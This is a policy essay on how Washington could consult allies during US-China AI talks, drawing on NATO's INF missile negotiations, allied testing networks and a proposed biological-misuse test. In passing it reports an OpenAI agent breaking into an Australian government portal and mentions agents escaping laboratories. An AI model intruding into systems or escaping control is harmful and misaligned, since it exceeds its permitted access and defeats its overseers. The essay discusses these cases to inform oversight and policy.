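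Americans regained access first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg News (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos access for its international partners. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

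The suspension shows that an ally can lose access to a model within hours because of a decision it had no part in. A hospital in Osaka that relies on such a model to find security holes in its network has to plan for that. The suspension was unrelated to the China talks, so it is not evidence that Washington would trade allies' access for something from Beijing.

### How the arrangements compare

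| | Speed | Secrecy | Bargaining strength | Acceptance by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies first | Slow, since many capitals must agree | Good in a small group, poor in a large one | Greatest, if the allies stay united | Good among allies, doubtful in China |
| Two powers first | Quick to agree, slower to carry out | Best | Only what Washington itself controls | Poor, because others had no say |
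| One table | Quick for a general statement, very slow for detail | Worst | Spread among many governments | Best |

Direct talks are slower than they look, because agreeing with only one other government saves time in the negotiation but not in building what was agreed. In mid-November, the incident channel announced in September was still not operational, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

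A common allied position takes longer to reach and is harder to change. If Beijing makes a useful counteroffer on the second day of talks, an American negotiator who represents ten governments cannot simply accept it. China could also offer one of the ten a better deal on minerals or market access and wait for the group to split. But a position that ten governments have already signed is worth more to Beijing than one that the next American president may drop.

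The role of allies should therefore depend on the subject. An emergency notice has to travel between two capitals in hours, so the United States and China should design the communication line themselves, with a rule for warning any third country that an incident affects. A testing method has to work in many laboratories, so work on it should start with the people who run them. For a general principle, such as human control, including many countries has little drawback because nobody has to reveal anything.

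### The bodies that already exist

For testing, Washington can use an existing allied group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, they completed their first guidance document for outside testers. The document covers choosing what to measure, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International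 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network has also run joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, which examined agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Britain, Australia and the EU ran hacking exercises on two open models. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed only about 60 to 70 per cent of the safety tasks, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The tests differed too much for a strict comparison.

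The findings about method are more useful to a negotiator. AI systems acting as judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. In the hacking exercises, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the results may have understated their skill. Institutes that trust one another and wanted the same answer still had trouble measuring the same thing, and the trouble would be greater with China. The United States, which founded the network, is not listed as a participant in this test.

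The G7 brings together the leaders of seven large democracies and the EU, and in 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It can give a common position political weight, but it has no laboratories, and neither South Korea nor Australia is a member. Its usefulness also depends on whether the American president wants to use it. Camp and Bachman read Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit as a sign that the Trump administration might prefer to move away from governing AI through groups of countries.

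The administration does favour one group, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative it created on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the founding members in December 2025 as the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India joined in February. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By late November the initiative had 26 signatories.

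On 15 November, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they called it a shared endeavour to safeguard two things:

- sensitive technologies, including software, materials and knowledge, whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or economic leverage over the signatories;
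- critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and communications, whose disruption or hostile control would do significant harm.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposed subjects, including "SI security and resilience". A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence, so Trump's preferred term is a problem for some American partners as well as for Beijing.

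The declaration is a statement of common understanding that creates no inspectors and sets no penalties. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's machines, belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign the declaration, and neither did the EU. Six governments belong to both the San Francisco group and the testing network: the United States, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They would be a natural core for technical work, though leaving out Canada and France would mean losing two institutes that already take part in joint tests.

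### Reducing danger and staying ahead

Allies cooperate on AI for two purposes that call for opposite treatment of China. One is to reduce accidents and keep dangerous tools from terrorists, which is easier if Chinese laboratories adopt the same precautions. The other is to keep a lead over China, which depends partly on keeping chips and methods from those laboratories. A group that pursues both has to decide whether it wants China to see each paper it writes.

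Both existing groups mix the purposes to some degree. NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its part in the testing network aimed to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The same announcement listed technical practices that a Chinese tester could use just as well, but a Chinese official who reads those aims may well decline to look at the practices.

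Pax Silica leans much further towards keeping the lead. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China on supply chains. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration under the initiative, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, told the signatories that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The proposed working group on security could still do good work on protecting data centres, but it would be poorly suited to deciding that a model was too dangerous to release.

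A single body could still make sense, because small governments have few people who understand frontier models and cannot send them to every meeting. Safety and defence officials can also use the same tests. When a test shows how well a model can attack a power grid, safety officials learn what to guard against and defence officials learn how far ahead a country is.

The Cold War suggests a better division. From about 1950, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device, the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met with the Soviet Union in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. That group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. CoCom continued, so Moscow was working with the allies on nuclear exports while they restricted its own access to technology.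 Both sides accepted this inconsistency because they wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Allies could do the same with AI by keeping supply chains and export enforcement in Pax Silica and tests for shared dangers in the network. Each group would have its own documents and, where allies have enough staff, its own people. The network could then show Beijing its methods without sharing information about chips. The separation would be imperfect because the same ministers would receive reports from both groups.

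### Whether the group has to be democratic

Helberg has presented Pax Silica as promoting open, democratic innovation, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026), but some of its members are not democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose rulers do not face elections, and Kazakhstan, which The National lists among the members, is an authoritarian state. Washington evidently chose these three countries for what they can supply.

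There are good reasons to choose members by relevance. The Emirates have the money and energy for very large data centres and a separate AI partnership with Washington. Qatar is one of the largest producers of helium, which chip factories need. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, runs one of the most active AI testing institutes. If an attack on a democracy's network starts in a Gulf data centre, the people able to stop it will be in the Gulf.

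A group chosen for shared values has a different advantage, because its members can agree on how far a government may use AI against its own people. This matters for security work because the same method for finding holes in a phone can protect a journalist or help the police read her messages. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military operatives admitted, in a settlement with US prosecutors, to working for an Emirati company that carried out hacking operations for the Emirati government. A testing institute that shares its most sensitive cyber results with such a government takes a real risk. Courts, legislatures and a free press also make it somewhat harder for a democracy to break its word in secret.

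Even democracies have few common rules on AI and national security, the area that matters most for these talks. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. The United States and the EU also disagree about how much to regulate AI companies.

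A sensible rule would tie membership to what the members share. To share information on supply chains and incident reports, a government would only need to be relevant to the subject. To share raw results on hacking or surveillance, it would also have to accept limits on their use and let an independent party check that it complies. This rule would exclude some democracies and might admit a few other governments.

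Beijing objects to such groups in general. When the ten governments published their declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groupings. According to VOA, the State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country.

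Mao's charge has some force against Pax Silica, whose American supporters openly discuss competition with China, but "ideological" fits less well, given who has joined. In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai with 29 founding members, and by late November it had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, which suggests that the division between them is still fairly loose.

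The charge is more serious when a closed group writes a rule and expects outsiders to obey it. Letting outsiders comment before the rule is final is a better answer than calling the group open, which does little to address the charge.

### A common test for biological misuse

Suppose Washington wants a common test of whether an AI model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and wants Beijing to match it within two years.

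A simple version could ask 200 volunteers with no laboratory training to complete the same practical exercise with harmless bacteria. Half would be allowed to use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. If 20 people in the first group and 35 in the second succeed, the model seems to have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27 points. If the agreed danger level were 10 points, one government could say that the model had crossed it and another could say that this was unproven. The governments would therefore have to agree on the number of volunteers, the danger level and how to treat doubtful results, as well as the exercise itself.

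Under the allies-first arrangement, the testing network would write the method. It would have to start nearly from the beginning, because its third joint test covered fraud, leaks and hacking but not biology. On the American side, NIST has begun to gather people by restarting a task group on chemical and biological security in its consortium of outside organisations. The network's members could publish how the test works while a few kept the exact tasks and results secret. Canada's institute has recommended such selective disclosure for biological and chemical data.

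The network took about 20 months from its founding to produce its first guidance document, so developing a biological test in one year would be fast. The test would probably be sound, and European, Japanese and Korean developers could start using it at once. Beijing, however, would receive a finished test from a group it cannot join. It could reject the test, or announce that its existing checks for forbidden content already serve the same purpose.

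If the two powers went first, officials could agree in a few sessions on the danger level and on what to measure. China would find the test harder to disown because it had helped write it. But the American delegation could not share confidential British results without London's consent, so it would have to do without much of Britain's experience. Going first would also cause trouble in Europe, where the EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models already lists biological weapons among the risks they should assess. If Washington and Beijing chose a different measure, a company could pass one test and fail the other, and Brussels would have little reason to defer to a method it had not seen.

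At a summit like Bletchley, 28 governments could endorse the idea quickly. They have nearly done so already, since the Bletchley declaration names biotechnology as a special concern. But no responsible government would discuss the tasks themselves in front of 27 others. The summit would hand the work to experts, and somebody would still have to decide whether to include Chinese experts. The seven countries that met in London in 1975 avoided part of this problem by keeping the group small, but countries outside it later denounced it as a cartel.

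For this test, the best course is to let the allies begin and bring Beijing in before they finish. The network would draft the method in about nine months and keep its tasks secret. Washington would then give the draft to Chinese testers, set a date for comments and promise to answer each one in writing. China and the allies would each develop their own secret tasks using the same method. This would add a few months, and some in Washington will dislike giving Chinese experts an early look at how the allies think about measurement, even though they would not see the tasks.

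To see whether the Chinese test matched, both sides would run their own version on the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, which anybody can download. They would tell each other only whether each model was above the danger level, below it, or too close to call. If the allies found the Chinese model dangerous and Beijing found it safe, the experts would have a specific disagreement to examine. The check would not cover closed models, and since the leading American models are closed, Beijing would be right to point out that the arrangement exposes Chinese developers more than American ones.

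## Consulting allies and handling their own talks with Beijing

Most rounds of the dialogue will consist of a few American and Chinese officials meeting for a day or two, without allies present. To contribute, allies need to be consulted while the American position can still change. Maynard Glitman, an American diplomat who later negotiated with the Soviet Union on missiles, recalled in an oral history that he once flew to Tokyo at a day's notice during a dispute over steel. He delivered bad news to the foreign and trade ministries, then rushed to catch a plane home before the announcement. The warning came too late for the Japanese to change anything.

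### Before, during and after a round

Before a round of talks, Washington should ask allies what worries them about the agenda and agree with them on what it will not trade away. That could include arms sales to Taiwan, the allies' own export licences, their access to American models, and test results they shared in confidence. Consulting them takes about a month, because a foreign ministry has to ask its defence, trade and technology colleagues before it can give a useful answer.

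The September round may have left allies much less time. On 16 September Curi and Caputo reported that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. The New York talks began four days later, which left an ally that relied on the news barely enough time to call a meeting. Washington may have told some governments earlier in private.

Beijing would gain little from a leak at this stage revealing that Washington will not bargain over arms for Taiwan, and Washington might even choose to publish that position. A leaked record of the allies' concerns would be more useful to Beijing, because it would show where the allies disagree with Washington and with one another. American officials should therefore collect concerns from one government at a time and circulate only the agreed list.

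During the talks, a member of the delegation can call a named official in each of a few capitals every evening. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU would be a sensible group because they either test models or might have to carry out part of a deal. The caller would tell them which subjects came up and whether anything touched the agreed list, but would not read out draft wording. This takes an hour or two a day, and more if an ally objects. Leaks do the most harm at this stage, because the Chinese team may withdraw an offer that appears in a newspaper before Xi has approved it. The risk also grows with the number of readers. A note sent to five officials in each capital has 30 readers if it goes to six capitals and 150 if it goes to 30.

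If Washington consults only a small group of allies, the others will resent it. The European Leadership Network, in *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019), concluded from NATO's missile debates that consultation should involve all allies equally and that the United States should "lead but listen". Washington can follow that advice by sending every ally the same questions before a round of talks and giving every ally the same briefing afterwards. This is much harder in the middle of a negotiation, when 30 governments cannot all reply overnight.

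After the talks, Washington should tell allies the result before they read about it in the press. A spoken briefing takes a few hours, while a written summary may take two weeks because lawyers have to decide what it can include. The main risk is that frank remarks by Chinese officials will leak to a newspaper in an allied country, so the two delegations should agree beforehand what each may tell third countries. Bessent argued in New York that "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to The Business Times, and allies could reasonably ask for some transparency as well.

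Allies need to receive incident notices without waiting for a briefing. An OpenAI agent has already got into an Australian government portal, so the next victim could also be an ally. A confidential channel between Washington and Beijing would make it harder to warn that ally unless the channel's rules allowed such warnings. Intelligence services often write reports in two parts, with a short second part that they may share. An AI incident notice could list the target, the time and the protective steps in that second part, which Washington could send to the affected ally within hours without first asking Beijing.

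### How NATO consulted on missiles

The best historical test is the negotiation over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe but not most of the United States. West Europeans feared that the United States would not risk its own cities to answer an attack on theirs. In October 1977 NATO created a High Level Group of officials to study the problem, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

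On 12 December 1979, after two years of such work, foreign and defence ministers agreed to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and at the same time offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. France did not attend the meeting. Under this "dual-track decision", as published by NATO (1979), only the United States would negotiate, but the allies had helped to write its guidelines, which included equal limits for both sides that each could verify. The ministers also set up a high-level Special Consultative Group to follow the talks continuously and report to them.

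The allies even influenced the name of the talks. Shortly before he became the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze flew to Europe and found that officials there disliked the phrase "theater nuclear forces" because it implied that a nuclear war could be confined to Europe. According to his account in *Nitze on INF Terminology*, their objection led to the weapons being called intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF.

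Allies did not always agree with the positions they defended. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, a plan known as the zero option. According to Barton's *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?*, Britain supported the American position despite deep misgivings.

Washington did not always consult its allies, either. In the summer of 1982 Nitze privately explored a compromise with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, on a walk outside Geneva. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, covers the episode. Both capitals rejected the deal. Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, later complained that nobody had asked him, although it would have kept the most controversial American missiles out of his country.

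The alliance held together under considerable strain. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* describes mass demonstrations in Western Europe against the missiles. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, which did not resume until 1985.

### The surprise at Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, at little more than a week's notice. Washington did plan to consult. A White House memo of 6 October, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Reykjavik Preparatory Meeting (2)* folder, lists the steps under consideration:

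- four days before the meeting, a message from Reagan to the NATO allies, Japan and Australia;
- two days before, a briefing for the NATO allies in Brussels;
- the day after, a briefing by Secretary of State George Shultz for NATO foreign ministers.

The Asian allies were an afterthought in the memo. It anticipated that the State Department would suggest briefing them in Brussels, but favored doing so in Washington, followed by a trip to Tokyo, Seoul, Canberra and Beijing.

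American officials doubted that Gorbachev would offer much that was new, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*. Shultz recalled in *What Really Happened at Reykjavik* that the allies at the Brussels briefing thought Washington was being too rigid. In Reykjavik that weekend, Reagan was far more flexible than they wanted. He proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. They also agreed provisionally to remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The meeting ended without a deal because Gorbachev insisted on confining research for Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory.

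Yost (1987), in *The Reykjavik Summit and European Security*, explains why this alarmed West Europeans. Earlier in 1986 the allies had agreed that they would rather keep a few American missiles in Europe than none. Britain and France relied heavily on ballistic missiles for their own nuclear forces, and Shultz said right after the summit that Washington would have to persuade them to give theirs up too. In November Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher went to Washington and got Reagan to reaffirm that Britain would receive American Trident missiles.

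Shultz remembered the allied reaction differently, writing that NATO's foreign ministers responded positively to his briefing and considered the summit an astounding achievement. Yost argues that the allies' public praise overstated their support. He quotes Robert O'Neill, who directed a strategic studies institute in London, as saying that everyone in the alliance was saying "exactly the opposite of what he thinks". Yost is more convincing, because Thatcher would hardly have needed new assurances if she had been content, and by Shultz's own account Rozanne Ridgway, one of the two officials who had briefed the allies in Brussels, thought the new policy endangered the alliance. Ministers may well have praised the summit to Shultz's face despite their doubts, which is a good reason to ask allied officials for their objections in private.

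In February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Yost writes that West European governments felt they had little choice but to agree, partly because they did not want to be seen blocking arms control. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, almost exactly eight years after NATO's decision. Edward Rowny, who advised Reagan on arms control, recalled that the number of open issues rose from 36 five weeks before the signing to 41 three weeks before it.

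Consultation on the same treaty was weaker when the United States decided to leave it. Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and allied ambassadors met American officials to discuss the treaty five days later. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council discusses INF* (2018), Washington had engaged its allies regularly on the treaty since 2014, when it first accused Russia of a violation. The allies therefore knew the complaint well, but many learned of the decision from the news.

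### What carries over to AI

Several of NATO's practices would suit talks on AI. With a standing group that meets on fixed dates, consultation does not depend on someone arranging each meeting. Glitman says NATO ambassadors tried out positions at an informal lunch on Tuesdays before stating them formally on Wednesdays, which gave governments a chance to back down quietly. In 1979, NATO ministers agreed on principles, left the wording to the negotiator, and tied the offer of talks to a missile deployment that would go ahead if the talks failed. Allies could do the same with AI by keeping their export controls and testing in place during the talks and deciding beforehand what would justify changing them.

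The allies' influence over the missiles is much harder to reproduce for AI. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had agreed to host the missiles and could have refused, and Soviet inspectors later needed their consent to visit the bases. Allies do not host AI systems in that way. A data centre near London may run an American model, but a company put the model there, and Britain has no agreed say in what Washington promises Beijing about it. Some allies have influence through chipmaking machines or testing institutes, but most have neither.

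Another difference is that the governments of the 1980s owned the missiles and could destroy them, while an American promise about frontier models depends on a handful of companies. These companies may know more about an incident than the Treasury does. Many have customers in allied countries, and some have testing agreements there, so allies can also question them directly.

Japan, South Korea and Australia would have to be at the centre of any consultation over talks with China, but they do not belong to NATO. In 1986 their interests depended on Washington's goodwill, and they had it. Reagan held out for cuts in Soviet missiles in Asia partly to avoid leaving his Asian allies with a bigger problem, according to a White House briefing kept in the same Reagan library folder. These countries also have more to lose than Western Europe did, because they trade far more with China than NATO members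 did with the Soviet Union.

### The allies' own talks with China

Australia has the newest official channel. On 20 November 2026, a day after the Trump-Xi meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met Xi in Shenzhen and then flew to Beijing to meet Premier Li Qiang. Albanese and Li agreed in a joint statement to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and application, UDN reported. Berliner Zeitung's *China und Australien* notes that they made no specific agreement to develop AI together. Five days earlier, Australia had signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

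The word "application" means the dialogue covers more than safety. Li told Albanese that he wanted AI to be one of the highlights of bilateral trade. China buys about a quarter of Australia's exports, and the meetings took place during tense negotiations over iron ore, according to The Straits Times' *Xi hails ‘comprehensive turnaround’ in China-Australia ties*. No public evidence suggests that Beijing has linked AI to the iron ore negotiations, but Australian officials will know how much China could offer or withhold.

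Singapore, a close American partner but not a treaty ally, works with both the United States and China. On 21 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and Li agreed in Beijing to deepen cooperation on AI, according to the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper. Singapore and China have also had a digital policy dialogue since 2024. Singapore has a dialogue with the United States on critical technologies and belongs to the allied testing network. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of research priorities for AI safety. Singapore is a small state with good testers, and it can work with both powers partly because neither sees it as a rival.

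Other governments have arranged less, or have made less of it public.

- The EU and China held high-level digital dialogues in 2020 and 2023, and AI was among the subjects of the second. France issued its own joint declaration on AI with China when Xi visited Paris in May 2024.
- Britain invited China to Bletchley Park, and officials from the two countries appear to have discussed AI since then, but little is public about the results.
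- Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Beijing in January 2026. The best-known results concerned electric cars and canola, and no regular AI dialogue appears to be public.
- Japan and South Korea hold three-way summits with China. The one in Seoul in May 2024 touched on AI, but produced no known channel for AI security. Relations between Tokyo and Beijing then worsened sharply in November 2025, after Japan's prime minister spoke about a possible military response to an attack on Taiwan.

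### Messengers or targets

Australian testers could compare notes with Chinese testers on a harmless test, at less political risk than Americans would face, and then tell Washington what they had learned about Chinese methods. An ally could also carry a message if Beijing suspended its talks with the United States, but that channel might close too. Chinese ministers refused calls from their Australian counterparts for about two years from 2020, and Beijing might well cut off American allies in a crisis over Taiwan.

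The argument against allies holding their own talks is that Beijing can offer each partner something different and use each one's answer against the others. It could tell Canberra that Washington had already accepted a definition of a serious incident, and tell Washington the same about Canberra. It could also reward a government that went easy on Chinese open models. Moscow tried similar tactics in the 1980s. According to Yost, it proposed that the United States break its Trident agreement with Britain. It also hoped that West European support for removing the missiles would turn into pressure on Reagan to limit missile defence. Rowny recalled that Washington refused to let a deal with Moscow affect its agreements with other countries. Gorbachev eventually stopped linking the removal of the missiles to limits on missile defence.

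The Soviet attempts failed because the allies shared information and largely kept to a common position. The same precaution should make the channels with Beijing more useful than dangerous. Before meeting Chinese officials on AI, each ally would tell the small group the date and agenda, and afterwards it would report anything that concerned the others. It would not discuss another government's confidential results or accept a trade favour in return for a position on safety. Washington would have to follow the same rules, because it can hardly expect Canberra to report on its talks with Li Qiang if Canberra learns about Bessent's talks with He Lifeng from the newspapers.

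### The United Nations and Shanghai

Allies also meet China in forums open to everyone. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while China and many US allies voted in favour.

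R. David Edelman of Brookings heard calls at a UN conference in Geneva for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the Brookings podcast he called the idea powerful but gave two reasons for doubt. International organisations may be even worse than national governments at keeping up with the technology, and "intergovernmental" usually means that the private companies that largely developed AI are not invited. He therefore expects talks between the United States and China to stay at the forefront.

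China's own forum is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. None of the founding members named in the press belongs to the G7 or NATO.

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, calls the World AI Cooperation Organization a push to shape global governance outside the UN system. The founding agreement says the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, since a body can support the UN's aims and still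 compete with it for attention and money. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO will probably appeal to poorer countries for practical reasons. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and at the same conference he promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. The aims Xinhua reports, such as keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, do not give WAICO power to inspect laboratories or enforce rules, so allies have little reason to fear it as a regulator. But if allies offer poorer countries less help with AI than China does, many of those countries will see China as the more useful partner when standards come to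 a vote.

Work that benefits from wide participation belongs in these forums. The UN panel can publish a common account of the evidence on misuse and loss of control, which American and Chinese officials can both cite without conceding anything to each other. Countries in the UN dialogue can agree on terms and collect anonymous statistics on incidents, so that those without a testing institute also learn from the incidents. The UN, WAICO or the allies can provide training, and poorer countries benefit if all three compete to do so.

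Washington and Beijing have to deal with some matters directly, including warnings about an incident in progress, the role of AI in their nuclear forces, and any limit on what their own laboratories may release. A forum of more than a hundred governments is too slow for the warnings and too open for the nuclear questions, and it could not make either country obey a limit on its laboratories. The two governments can still report their general conclusions to the UN, which would partly answer the complaint that they are deciding for everyone.

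### A sample calendar for one round

This calendar counts from the first day of the meeting, which is day 0. The small group consists of the six partners suggested above.

| Day | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| −42 | Washington sends the draft agenda headings and asks for a page of concerns | All allies |
| −28 | Answers arrive, and American officials follow up with each government separately | All allies |
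| −21 | A secure video meeting agrees on what Washington will not trade | Small group |
| −14 | Washington explains the agreed list in person and takes objections | All allies |
| −7 | Washington describes any planned joint text; allies give the dates of their own talks with Beijing | Small group |
| −2 | A last call covers changes to the agenda | Small group |
| 0 | An evening call, repeated on each day of the meeting, covers subjects raised and anything that touches the list | Small group |
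| +1 | A spoken briefing takes place before Washington publishes its readout | Small group, then all allies |
| +3 | American representatives brief Taiwan separately | Taiwan |
| +14 | Washington sends a written summary and any test methods it may share | All allies |
| +30 | A review compares the result with the concerns collected at the start | All allies |
| Any day | The shareable part of an incident notice goes out within hours | The affected country |

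The delegation also needs a rule for handling unexpected offers, something Reagan lacked in Reykjavik. If Chinese officials make an offer that involves anything on the agreed list, the American lead should tell them he will answer the next day, then call the small group that evening.

The 42 days of preparation would have fitted into the 55 days between the September and November summits, but would have overlapped with the follow-up to the September round. When leaders meet at shorter notice, officials can compress the preparation into a week by asking for concerns seven days before the meeting, agreeing on the list four days before and making the last call the day before. This becomes easier after the first full round, because the list will change little and US officials only have to ask what is new.

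## Judging whether the dialogue works

Legislators, journalists and most allied officials will never see the minutes of a US-China session on AI. They have to judge the dialogue by what is public, and the most visible signs, such as handshakes and meeting dates, are poor evidence that it has made anyone safer.

### Seven signs, from weakest to strongest

**Meetings held on schedule** show that both governments still give the dialogue some priority. But meetings take little effort, and a vague schedule is easy to meet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November, while UDN reported that the two sides had agreed on the fourth quarter. A session on 30 December would be late under both governments' texts but on time under UDN's account.

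One sign that the dialogue works is that the same officials keep returning, which lets each round build on the last. Bessent and He Lifeng keep meeting, but they would do so for trade even if the AI talks had ended. It would be better evidence if deputies and engineers who work only on AI kept returning.

The two governments' September readouts match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology, so officials probably negotiated the wording. But the shared sentence commits the governments only to exchange views on risks and benefits. A match is better evidence that the dialogue works when the wording could later embarrass one of them.

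**Agreed definitions** matter more because they limit what a government can later claim. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A definition can be so narrow that nothing qualifies, or it can mean different things in the two languages. Outsiders can check for both problems by applying the English and Chinese versions to a known case, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

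If a test of the communication channel is announced a week ahead, it shows only that the equipment works. An unannounced test at night would also show whether someone was available and allowed to reply. Neither test shows what would happen during a dispute, when a government may refuse to answer.

A real notice of an incident is stronger evidence than a test because sending one is somewhat embarrassing. The notice could still be trivial, false or sent after newspapers have reported the incident. Silence could mean either that nothing happened or that somebody hid it. The two governments could keep notices confidential but publish a yearly total, including how many they sent before the press reported the incident.

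A change in domestic practice is one possible sign that the dialogue works. An American law requiring laboratories to report escaped agents would reduce danger even if China did nothing in return. So would a Chinese developer's decision to hold back an open model that had failed a biological test. But it is hard to know whether the talks caused such a change. China's one-hour rule for reporting some network incidents, for example, took effect ten months before the September agreement, so it can't be credited to the dialogue. A new rule may also not be followed in practice.

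### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, exactly eleven years before the White House announced the AI dialogue, Barack Obama and Xi promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking or knowingly support such theft. The promise covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, not ordinary espionage such as stealing military plans or diplomatic cables.

| Date | What happened |
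|---|---|
| February 2013 | The American security company FireEye counts about 60 network break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in a month |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye's count begins to fall |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi make the promise |
| October 2015 | CrowdStrike, another security company, reports attempts against seven American technology and drug companies since the promise, the first of them a day after it |
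| May 2016 | FireEye's monthly count is below 10 |
| March 2018 | The US Trade Representative finds that Chinese commercial hacking has continued |
| December 2018 | US prosecutors charge two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign that hit more than 45 technology companies, and officials accuse China of breaking the promise |

The number of break-ins FireEye recorded fell by more than 80 per cent between the first count and the last, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. FireEye's June 2016 report, which covered 262 break-ins by 72 groups, suggested that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure also contributed. Washington had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and later threatened sanctions.

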